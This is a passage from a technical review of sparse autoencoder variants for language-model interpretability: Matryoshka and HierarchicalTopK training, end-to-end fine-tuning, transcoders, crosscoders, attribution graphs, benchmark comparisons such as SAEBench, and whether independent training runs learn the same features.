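The first prefix of a Matryoshka autoencoder is in effect a narrow autoencoder, so it should hedge too. In the spelling example, a first prefix of one feature would lower its own error by tilting towards "short", as the single feature did above. "Feature Hedging: Correlated Features Break Narrow Sparse Autoencoders" concludes that nested training reduces absorption but increases hedging.

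They also propose a way to balance absorption and hedging. Absorption adds a negative component of the specific concept to the general feature's encoder row, and hedging adds a positive one, so the right mixture could cancel them out. Their version multiplies the loss of each prefix by a weight $\beta_m$. Setting every weight to 1 gives a standard Matryoshka autoencoder, and setting all but the full dictionary's weight to 0 gives an ordinary sparse autoencoder. On artificial data with one general concept and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix gave nearly perfect features, while a weight of 0 led to absorption and a very large one to hedging.

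For Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues used prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 features, and multiplied the weight by a constant factor at each step from the largest prefix to the smallest. A factor of about 0.75 worked best overall, giving the full dictionary a weight of 1 and the smallest prefix a weight of 0.32. Averaged over ten training runs, this improved results on sparse probing, splitting and the second erasure test compared with both standard Matryoshka and ordinary training, and absorption stayed low. Results on the first erasure test were better with larger factors. The researchers couldn't explain why, since the two erasure tests are supposed to measure the same thing.

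This smallest prefix is much narrower than the 2,048 features Bussmann and colleagues used, so hedging was probably a bigger problem here, and the best factor for their design may be closer to 1. No single weight can be right for every pair of concepts, because the balance depends on how often the two occur together. The researchers suggest learning a separate weight for each feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the nested loss keeps early features general but doesn't guarantee that the same useful ones will appear in another training run or at another L0.

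### HierarchicalTopK

One can also nest the number of active features instead of the width. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability and Accuracy*, call this HierarchicalTopK. For each token, it ranks the features by strength, reconstructs the activation from the strongest one, then the strongest two, and so on up to $K$, and averages the errors:

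$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert_2^2$$

This extends OpenAI's remedy for overfitting to $k$, which calculated the loss at only two levels of sparsity. The extra computation is small, because each reconstruction adds only one direction to the previous one. With specialised GPU code, a training step took about as long as one for TopK. Calculating the loss for only every eighth value of $j$ gave equally good results.

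On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one HierarchicalTopK dictionary with $K = 128$ reconstructed activations at least as well as separate TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders trained for particular sparsity levels. Its autointerpretability score was almost the same with 128 active features as with 32, whereas TopK and BatchTopK scored lower at 128. It also kept more features in use when the researchers lowered $k$ after training. BatchTopK performed better above 128 active features, which was outside the training range.

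The method therefore removes the need to train a new autoencoder for each $k$, but it doesn't show which $k$ is right. Balagansky and colleagues didn't test for splitting or absorption, and there is reason to expect their loss to encourage absorption. When only the strongest feature can be active in the spelling example, separate features reconstruct "short" with an error of 1, while an absorbing feature that points along (1, 1) reconstructs it with no error.

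## Can training target what the model computes?

The loss functions described so far compare a reconstruction with the original activation, but they don't measure how the reconstruction affects the language model's output. Since 2024, researchers have tried training autoencoders to preserve the model's predictions instead. They have also built related networks, called transcoders, that imitate the model's computation, not just its activations.

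### Why squared error can favour the wrong features

Training on squared error favors the features that reduce that error most. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions and each occurs on 10% of tokens, one with strength 4 and the other with strength 1. Leaving out the strong concept adds an average squared error of $0.1 \times 16 = 1.6$, while leaving out the weak one adds only 0.1. If the dictionary has room for one more feature, training will add the strong concept, even if the later layers don't use it and the next token depends entirely on the weak one.

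In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary autoencoders waste much of their capacity this way. They found that an ordinary autoencoder accurately reproduces a direction in GPT-2 small that has little effect on the model's predictions.

### End-to-end training

Their alternative puts the reconstruction into the language model, runs the remaining layers, and compares the resulting predictions $\hat{y}$ with the original ones, $y$. The language model's weights stay frozen. The full version of the loss is

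$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \sum_i f_i + \frac{\beta}{N-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{N-1} \lVert \hat{x}^{(k)} - x^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

where $N$ is the number of layers and $l$ is the autoencoder's layer. The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The last term, called downstream reconstruction, is the squared error in the activations of later layers. Pure end-to-end training leaves it out. Neither version penalises errors at the autoencoder's own layer.

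The team trained all three kinds of autoencoder on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, starting with 46,080 features. These runs had similar delta loss:

| Training | L0 | Live features | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with downstream term | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At the same L0, both new versions had less than 45% of the ordinary autoencoder's delta loss. Training them took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the ordinary autoencoder twice as much text or a wider dictionary didn't noticeably improve it.

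The loss includes the downstream term because a model can reach the same prediction through different intermediate activations. Pure end-to-end training gave equally good predictions to ordinary training, but activations in later layers were much further from the originals. Two runs from different random starts also learned quite different features. Adding the downstream term made the runs learn similar features and reduced the errors in the last layers to about the level of ordinary training. At a similar L0, the features learned with this term had the same average autointerpretability scores as those from ordinary training.

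### A short fine-tune is usually enough

End-to-end training takes a lot of compute because each step has to run the language model forwards and backwards. It also rules out several common ways to reduce compute. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) gives the example of training six autoencoders at a model's middle layer. End-to-end training could increase the compute needed to collect activations by a factor of up to 48: 4 from the extra passes, 2 because the model can no longer stop halfway, and 6 because the autoencoders can't share saved activations.

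He therefore trained on squared error for most of the run and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. This closed 20% to 50% of the gap in prediction loss between the original model and the reconstructions. On Gemma 2 2B, with 500 million training tokens in total, the short fine-tune matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active features and took about half the time. At 20 active features it did worse and had not finished converging.

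The fine-tuning seems to correct a fairly simple error. Karvonen got more than half of the improvement by changing the autoencoder's weights with a rank-2 update, which can alter each weight matrix along only two directions. Small corrective layers placed after the autoencoder produced about 60% of the improvement, but added almost nothing to an autoencoder he had already fine-tuned. Much of the gap that Braun and colleagues attributed to unimportant features may therefore have a simpler cause.

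Better predictions didn't reliably make the features more useful. On SAEBench, fine-tuning made ReLU autoencoders better at detecting known concepts but worse at removing an unwanted concept from a classifier. The changes for TopK autoencoders were smaller and inconsistent. Full end-to-end training did notably worse than ordinary training on several measures, including absorption, despite a similar prediction loss. Karvonen suggests this is because end-to-end training uses consecutive tokens from the same text, while ordinary training shuffles them. He also points out that the model's own concepts may be more entangled than the benchmark assumes.

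McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned some of the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders with a general form of Karvonen's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

MSE is the reconstruction error, and training recalculates $\alpha$ for each batch but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. If the error is 0.2 and the divergence is 0.001, $\alpha$ is about 200, so both terms contribute 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, Karvonen's choice, the total is $(0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2$, the same as the reconstruction error alone, so the sparsity penalty keeps its relative weight when fine-tuning begins. A 1% reduction in either term also counts equally, and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the predictions. Without this adjustment, one would have to tune the balance for each model and layer, because Karvonen found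 that the two losses differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000.

### Transcoders

Even an autoencoder that preserves every prediction doesn't show how the model computes one feature from another. If one feature describes the input to an MLP layer and another describes the layer's output, thousands of neurons connect them. Each neuron responds nonlinearly, so the strength of the connection changes with the text.

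A transcoder replaces the MLP layer with a wider, sparse one. It has the same encoder and decoder as a sparse autoencoder, but it receives the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict the MLP's output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted output. In Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the main attraction is a simple formula for the effect of one feature on another in a later layer. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so feature $i$ contributes

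$$f_i \,(d_i \cdot w_j)$$

to the pre-activation of feature $j$ at the same token, where $d_i$ is the first feature's decoder direction and $w_j$ is the second one's encoder row. If $d_i$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $w_j$ is (0.5, 0.25), the inner product is 0.5. A strength of 4 then adds 2 to the later feature's pre-activation, and a strength of 2 adds 1. Only the strength depends on the text, while the 0.5 is a property of the weights.

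Effects between tokens pass through attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions. A head calculates an attention weight for each earlier token, a nonlinear step. It then applies a fixed matrix to each token's activation and adds up the weighted results. The model also rescales activations before each layer, which is nonlinear too. If one freezes the attention weights and scaling factors at their values for a particular prompt, only linear steps remain, so doubling a feature's strength at the earlier token doubles its effect at the later one. This analysis takes the attention pattern as given, so it can't explain that pattern.

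Because the weights are fixed, researchers can interpret some features without example texts. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one feature's encoder row by the embedding of every token in GPT-2's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

Transcoders did at least as well as autoencoders on sparsity and fidelity in three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison of 50 features of each kind from Pythia-410M, the researchers judged 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features interpretable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, some of the structure that transcoders find is already present in the MLP's neurons.

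### Skip connections

Part of what an MLP layer does is close to linear, such as rotating information that is already in the residual stream. An ordinary transcoder has to use up features on this. A skip transcoder adds a direct path from input to output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec} f + b_{dec} + W_{skip}\,x$$

The matrix $W_{skip}$ learns the linear part, and the features represent the rest. In Gemma Scope 2, adding the skip connection lowered the FVU at the same L0 for both single-layer transcoders and the multi-layer kind described below. This comparison somewhat favours the skip connection, because the connection adds parameters and L0 doesn't measure the information that passes through it. With the skip connection, the features may be cleaner, but they account for less of the layer's output.

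### Crosscoders

A concept often stays in the residual stream for many layers, so autoencoders trained separately on each layer learn it repeatedly. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which two concepts persist across five layers and combine to form a third, present in the last three layers. Single-layer autoencoders need 13 features to describe this, but three would be enough.

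A crosscoder learns one set of features for several layers. Its encoder sums contributions from all the layers, and each feature has a separate decoder direction for each layer. A single feature can therefore stand for one concept even if the model represents it differently at different layers. Lindsey and colleagues found that many features' decoder directions changed substantially from layer to layer.

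One experiment compared a crosscoder on an 18-layer model with 18 separate autoencoders, one per layer. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss and described the whole model's activity with far fewer active features. But it needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss, because training each of its features takes as much compute as training 18 single-layer features.

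The same method can compare two models, such as a model before and after fine-tuning, by treating them like two layers. Features with a decoder direction in only one model should then show how the models differ. But *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that these features tend to be dense and polysemantic, which makes them hard to interpret.

In an unrestricted crosscoder, a feature at layer 5 can depend on information that the model computes only at layer 15. A weakly causal crosscoder prevents this because each feature reads from one layer and reconstructs only that layer and later ones. Lindsey and colleagues found that, for the same compute, weakly causal crosscoders did slightly better than unrestricted ones and slightly worse than single-layer autoencoders. Gemma Scope 2 includes weakly causal crosscoders that cover four layers of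 each Gemma 3 model.

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

A cross-layer transcoder combines the two ideas. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell} f^{k}$$

where $f^k$ contains the features that read from layer $k$. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained these at Anthropic with JumpReLU and a tanh penalty, using up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

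A replacement model uses the predictions in place of every MLP layer. The best replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard because the team used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Still, the 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* continues to give about 50% as the result for full replacement.

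To study a prompt, the team freezes the attention patterns and scaling factors and adds back whatever the features fail to reconstruct. The resulting local replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt. An attribution graph is a diagram of this model's computation. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the reconstruction errors and the possible outputs. Each edge shows how much one node adds to another, and the edges entering a feature sum to its pre-activation.

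For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter, and from there to features that promote "DAG". Full graphs can have millions of edges, so the team removes the less influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, with a 20% drop in the share of behaviour the graph explains.

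Cross-layer features shorten the graphs. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in the first layer. For one prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with single-layer ones.

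Short paths also lose less to reconstruction error. If features supply 80% of the input at each step, a two-step path keeps 64% of the influence and a four-step path keeps 41%. In another of Anthropic's examples, the cross-layer and single-layer graphs had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78), which measure how much of each node's input doesn't come from errors. But their replacement scores, the share of influence on the output that one can trace all the way back to the prompt, were 0.61 and 0.37.

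McDougall and colleagues found a similar advantage on Gemma 3 1B. They ranked the features in each graph by influence and counted how many made up a given share of the total influence. Cross-layer transcoders needed fewer features than single-layer ones, and skip connections reduced the number further for both. Their published curves come from a single acronym prompt, but they report that the advantage of cross-layer transcoders held generally.

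### What attribution graphs leave out

Frozen attention is the most serious limitation. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, a model can predict "Sally" by looking up what followed the first "Aunt". The attribution graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the model attended to it. On multiple-choice questions, the graph shows the model copying the letter of the correct option but not how it identified that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that this makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a method for explaining attention patterns through pairs of interacting features.

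Reconstruction errors also leave gaps, because the graph doesn't show where they come from. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled text, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error, so the team couldn't trace the refusal to its source. The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can be important. For instance, Haiku answers questions about famous people partly because recognising the name suppresses its "can't answer" features.

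Outside researchers can now test these methods. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a library for drawing attribution graphs on open models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training cross-layer transcoders and reports replacement scores of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. This score is a share of influence in a graph that includes error corrections, so it doesn't mean an uncorrected replacement model would agree with the original 80% of the time.

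### The cost of covering many layers

Every cross-layer feature needs a decoder direction for its own layer and for each later one. A 20-layer model therefore needs $20 + 19 + \dots + 1 = 210$ decoder matrices, compared with 20 for single-layer transcoders. A 40-layer model needs 820, nearly four times as many. If every layer has the same number of features, the number of decoder weights grows with the square of the number of layers, and so does the compute in a simple implementation.

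Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that training one with 5 million features on the 9B model, with three times as much text, would take about 3,800 hours. They argue that the extra compute is worthwhile because cross-layer transcoders need far fewer features than single-layer ones, and so do at least as well for the same amount of training compute. In Gemma Scope 2, sparse kernels keep the growth in compute roughly proportional to the number of layers. The number of weights still grows with the square of the number of layers, so the team had to split the weights across many devices. The team trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

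McDougall and colleagues also saved training time by building multi-layer models out of single-layer ones. Matryoshka training had already put the most general features first, so they could take the first features from each layer. Joining these together gave many copies of the same concept, so they started with the earliest layer and, for each feature they chose, excluded its closest match in each later layer. The closest match is the feature that responds most strongly to the chosen feature's decoder direction, as measured by the inner product of its encoder row with that direction.

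The combined model begins with a high L0, based on the sum of the single-layer values, and training lowers L0 to the target over 50,000 steps. In one crosscoder, the decoder directions were still fairly similar to their starting values at the end of training. The team takes this as a sign that single-layer features are a good approximation to what the multi-layer model needs. It could also mean that training stayed close to its starting point and missed a better solution.

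### Does the replacement work the same way?

Two networks can produce the same outputs by different methods. Even a transcoder with no error on its training text might have learned a different function from the original model's, one that fails on other text. The cross-layer design adds to this risk because its shortcuts change the order of the computation's steps. In the Copenhagen example, the single-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph does not show it.

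Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. The graphs' estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of switching the first feature off. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew rapidly over further layers, and larger dictionaries made them somewhat worse, so a better reconstruction evidently doesn't guarantee a more faithful mechanism. The graphs are best treated as hypotheses to check by experiment, as Anthropic does.

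Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns outputs and leaves this question open. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP layers of an image generator with transcoders, without error corrections, and reported that the images kept their composition and style but lost fine detail. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that cross-layer and single-layer transcoders performed about equally well in a vision model. Both worked in the late layers but deteriorated when they replaced every layer for every part of the image.

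*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a transcoder replacement for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. Anthropic's figure was only 50%, but Anthropic tested on varied text and left out the easiest tokens, while this paper used prompts from the memory tasks it was studying. The paper concludes that poor transcoders can't explain why it found no circuit for extracting information in that model. Next-token agreement is too weak a test to support this conclusion, because a replacement could predict the same token through different computations.

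*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) offers a more direct test. It uses transcoders to capture how fine-tuning for reasoning changed the MLP layers of a Qwen model. To check the internal computation, the researchers replaced only some of the fine-tuned model's layers and let the original layers process the results. Without a training term called the bridging loss, the activations still had a low squared error, but these mixed models made much worse predictions. Squared error can therefore miss differences that affect what the model's own layers compute, the same weakness that led to end-to-end training.

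## Which variant is best, and do repeated training runs agree?

Most comparisons so far come from teams testing their own designs on measures they chose. In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic and the developers of a public benchmark ran many designs through the same tests. They easily showed that newer designs beat the original L1 autoencoder, but they had trouble ranking the newer ones. With every design, two training runs of the same autoencoder often learn different features.

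### How autointerpretability scores work

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical procedure. For each of 1,000 live features from an autoencoder, GPT-4o mini writes an explanation based on passages in which the feature fires, with the active tokens marked. A model then uses the explanation to predict which of 14 unmarked passages activate the feature. Two of these passages are among those that activate the feature most strongly, two come from a sample weighted by activation strength, and ten are random. The score is the accuracy of the predictions.

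This is easier than the original test, in which the model had to predict how strongly the feature fired on each token. If none of the random passages activates the feature, a model that always answered "no" would be right 10 times out of 14 (71%). Explanations that are too broad, as in Gao and colleagues' "stop" example, can also score well, because few random passages would expose the error.

Autointerpretability scores can rise when the autoencoder gets worse in other ways. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) selected training activations that were as far apart as possible rather than at random. This raised the scores in 79% of comparisons but generally made reconstruction worse.

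### Anthropic's comparisons in 2024

In June 2024, Anthropic checked whether Gated and TopK autoencoders had sacrificed interpretability for better sparsity-fidelity curves, as its own tanh penalty had seemed to do. Both designs had much better curves than the L1 baseline and were about equal to each other, although the team had spent less effort optimising them. The researchers then rated 100 features from 1 to 5 for consistency and for complexity, without knowing which design each came from. On the complexity scale, a single token scored 1 and a theme such as "feelings of togetherness" scored 5. They found no discernible difference between the designs. To keep the test blind, they hid the weakest activations, which look different in each design, so the ratings don't cover that range.

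Automatic scores for 200 to 250 features from each of four runs gave a similar result. A Gated run and a TopK run scored as well as an L1 run whose reconstruction error was much higher. Anthropic warned that the test may have been easier for the newer designs because they produce fewer weak activations. A TopK run with $k = 100$ had dozens of features that fired on more than a tenth of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. The densest features at $k = 20$ seemed fine, so the team recommended a low L0. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later argued that the correct L0 for Gemma 2 2B is 200 or more.

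In August 2024, Anthropic introduced two tests in which Claude 3 Haiku chooses between two answers, so guessing would score 50%. For the contrastive test, a language model writes two nearly identical sentences, only one of which involves a given concept, such as sarcasm or the placebo effect. Haiku receives the passages that most strongly activate a feature that fires on only one of the sentences, and picks the sentence it fires on. A feature that seems to represent flowers but fires on only some of them may score poorly on this test. In the sort test, Haiku receives the passages that most strongly activate each of two features, and picks the feature that a further passage activates.

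The team kept the three scores that best tracked training loss when it varied the width and training time of standard autoencoders. This assumes that lower loss means better features, which is disputed. The newer designs all beat the standard one on these scores, but the team thought its tests were too coarse to rank the newer designs against each other. It suggested choosing among them on practical grounds, such as ease of use and reliability at scale. The tanh penalty also no longer produced an unusual number of uninterpretable dense features. Anthropic's best guess was that other changes to its training recipe had solved the problem, but it had not tested this.

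### SAEBench

SAEBench is a much larger comparison. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders on the same text in the same order, using seven designs: ReLU with an L1 penalty, Gated, p-annealing, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. The autoencoders had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features and a wide range of L0, and each one read activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B or Pythia-160M. The benchmark has eight measures:

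| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations |
| Autointerpretability | How well a written explanation predicts where a feature fires |
| Sparse probing | Whether a single feature can detect a known concept, such as the language of a text |
| Absorption | How much of a first-letter concept comes from features other than the letter's main ones |
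| RAVEL | Whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, but not another, such as its language |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of dangerous biology but leaves other knowledge intact |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few features stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant trait |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing one class's features harms only that class's classifier |

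Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier. For example, a linear classifier trained to tell professors from nurses will also learn to use gender if all the professors in its training biographies are male and all the nurses are female. The test data contains equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

For example, suppose an activation contains two numbers: $g$, which is 1 for men and −1 for women, and $p$, which is 1 for professors and −1 for nurses. The biased classifier calculates $2g + p$ and answers "professor" if the result is positive. Gender always outweighs profession, so the classifier is right about male professors and female nurses but wrong about everyone else, which makes it 50% accurate.

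The benchmark next trains a probe to predict gender, finds the features that contribute most to the probe's output, and sets them to zero. The main results use 20 features. If the autoencoder has separate features for gender and profession, removing the gender features leaves only $p$, and the classifier is always right. If it instead has one feature for each combination, such as "female nurse", removing those features also removes the profession, and the classifier can only guess. The score is

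$$S = \frac{A_{abl} - A_{base}}{A_{oracle} - A_{base}}$$

where $A_{base}$ is the accuracy before the features are removed, $A_{abl}$ is the accuracy afterwards, and $A_{oracle}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the desired concept. If $A_{oracle}$ is 100%, the first dictionary scores $(1 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 1$ and the second scores $(0.5 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0$. A rise from 60% to 75% with an oracle at 90% would score 0.5.

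### Which design did best?

Variants with better sparsity-fidelity curves didn't reliably do better on the other measures. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. But p-annealing consistently had less absorption than Gated, and Matryoshka did best on most of the tests of whether features separate concepts.

Karvonen and colleagues rate Matryoshka best on five of the eight measures, for dictionaries of 65,000 features at the usual levels of L0, up to 200. It clearly leads on absorption, RAVEL and the two tests that remove features from classifiers. On the fifth measure, sparse probing, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) call it only "near best" in the updated post that first announced *SAEBench*. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka often loses its lead, and ReLU autoencoders do best on sparse probing. On Pythia-160M,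 Matryoshka's advantage in removing spurious correlations disappeared, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographic traits poorly.

The best width and L0 also depend on the measure. Wider dictionaries recovered more loss and had higher autointerpretability scores, but in most designs they had more absorption and did worse at removing spurious correlations. Scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation were higher with an L0 above 400, while interpretability was often better at a low L0. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They don't combine the measures into one score because the weights would be arbitrary.

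### How far can the benchmark be trusted?

The large differences between variants are more credible than the small ones. Sparse probing scores fall in a narrow range, and Gemma 2 2B performed well enough to be tested on only one of the available unlearning datasets. Ghosh and colleagues found that several scores did not rise steadily with training data, and autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens sometimes beat those trained on 500 million. Either the properties being measured need very little training data, or the measures are too noisy to detect the improvement.

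A flaw in an autoencoder can also improve its score. The first release of SAEBench reported low absorption in ReLU autoencoders. After the team improved its training recipe, ReLU autoencoders had the highest absorption of any design. The team believes the earlier ones scored well because many of their features were dead.

With its default settings, the current absorption measure can count any active feature with a positive component in the letter's direction as absorbing, however small that component is. Suppose an activation has a component of 5 in the "starts with S" direction. The main feature supplies 4, and 20 unrelated features supply 0.05 each. The measured absorption is then 20%, although no feature has taken over from the main one. This weakness is unlikely to explain Matryoshka's large lead, but it could change the order of designs with similar scores. Chanin's audit raised doubts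 about two other settings in the benchmark.

Most concepts in a language model have no labels, so the supervised measures test only a small part of each dictionary. Artificial data avoids this problem because the researcher chooses the concepts. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments with such data, a dictionary of mixed features had a lower reconstruction error than the correct one, which is the clearest evidence against ranking designs by reconstruction. But real activations may not have the structure the researcher built in.

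Makelov, Lange and Nanda, whose work Anthropic described in its June 2024 bulletin, tested autoencoders on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where GPT-2 small should answer "Mary". They built a reference dictionary from labels for the two names and their order. Autoencoders did worse than this dictionary, and those trained on general text did worse than those trained only on sentences of this kind. An autoencoder can therefore miss concepts that the model uses even in a simple, well-studied task.

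### Do two runs learn the same features?

In the founding work on sparse autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues found nearly the same Arabic-script feature in two different models. But Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared whole dictionaries and found much less agreement. Their autoencoders saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

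Features have no fixed order, so the comparison has to pair them first. Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. Suppose feature A1 has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to features B1 and B2 in the other dictionary, while A2 has similarities of 0.85 and 0.1. Both A1 and A2 are closest to B1, but the algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because $0.8 + 0.85$ is more than $0.9 + 0.1$. Paulo and Belrose match encoder rows and decoder directions separately, and call a feature shared if it has the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

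Two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their features. Two with 131,072 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Adding more runs increased the share of features with a match, but slowly. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder still had no match in any of the other eight.

Agreement fell as the dictionary got wider or $k$ increased, and it rose with longer training. The effect of $k$ suggests that absorption isn't the main cause of disagreement, because absorption gets worse when fewer features are active. Earlier studies found that over 90% of features were shared on GPT-2, but they used narrower ReLU autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with L1-trained ReLU and Gated autoencoders than with TopK. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that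 Song and others reached the opposite conclusion about TopK and ReLU. Different numbers of dead features may explain part of the conflict, but nobody has resolved it.

Unmatched features had lower autointerpretability scores on average, but some scored well. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to short groups of characters inside longer words. A single run can evidently miss features that a person would find meaningful.

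### Archetypal autoencoders and other remedies

Archetypal autoencoders, which Fel and others introduced for vision models in 2025, tie the dictionary to the data. Before training, an algorithm called k-means groups the activations into clusters and finds the centre of each. Every decoder direction must then stay close to a weighted average of these centres:

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

The rows of $D$ are the decoder directions and the rows of $C$ are the cluster centres. Each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that sum to 1, and each row of $\Lambda$ is a small correction with a limited length. Fel and others reported much better agreement between runs.

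Brzozowski and Chung argue that this agreement comes from the starting point. The standard implementation initially sets $W$ to the identity matrix, so each direction starts at one of the cluster centres. Every run uses the same centres, so the decoders are identical before training begins. To test this, they gave the same starting directions to an ordinary TopK autoencoder. These are their results on Pythia-160M, where a smaller distance means better agreement:

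| Autoencoder | Start | Distance between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Random | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal | Shared | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK | Shared | 0.112 | 91.4% |

With the shared start, runs of the ordinary autoencoder agreed with each other more closely than archetypal runs and reconstructed activations much better. They also agreed more closely on a vision model. When archetypal runs began from different random weights, they became more alike, but more slowly than ordinary TopK runs. After 50 million tokens, the distance between archetypal runs on a simpler measure was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for TopK.

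This is strong evidence that the shared start produced most of the reported benefit, although the experiments cover only one layer of a small language model and one class of images, and did not include a search for better settings. Agreement between runs that share a start is weak evidence that features are real, because both runs may preserve the same accident of initialisation. Brzozowski and Chung propose a competing remedy, aligned training, which brought independently started runs closer together in their own tests.

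### Different features in the same space

Two dictionaries can have no matching features and still reconstruct the same part of the activation. For example, suppose one dictionary contains (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the other contains (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). The vectors in each set are perpendicular and have length one. If both dictionaries also include the opposite directions, to handle negative values, each can reconstruct any activation in the space. But the highest cosine similarity between a feature in one dictionary and a feature in the other is ⅔, so no pair passes the 0.7 threshold.

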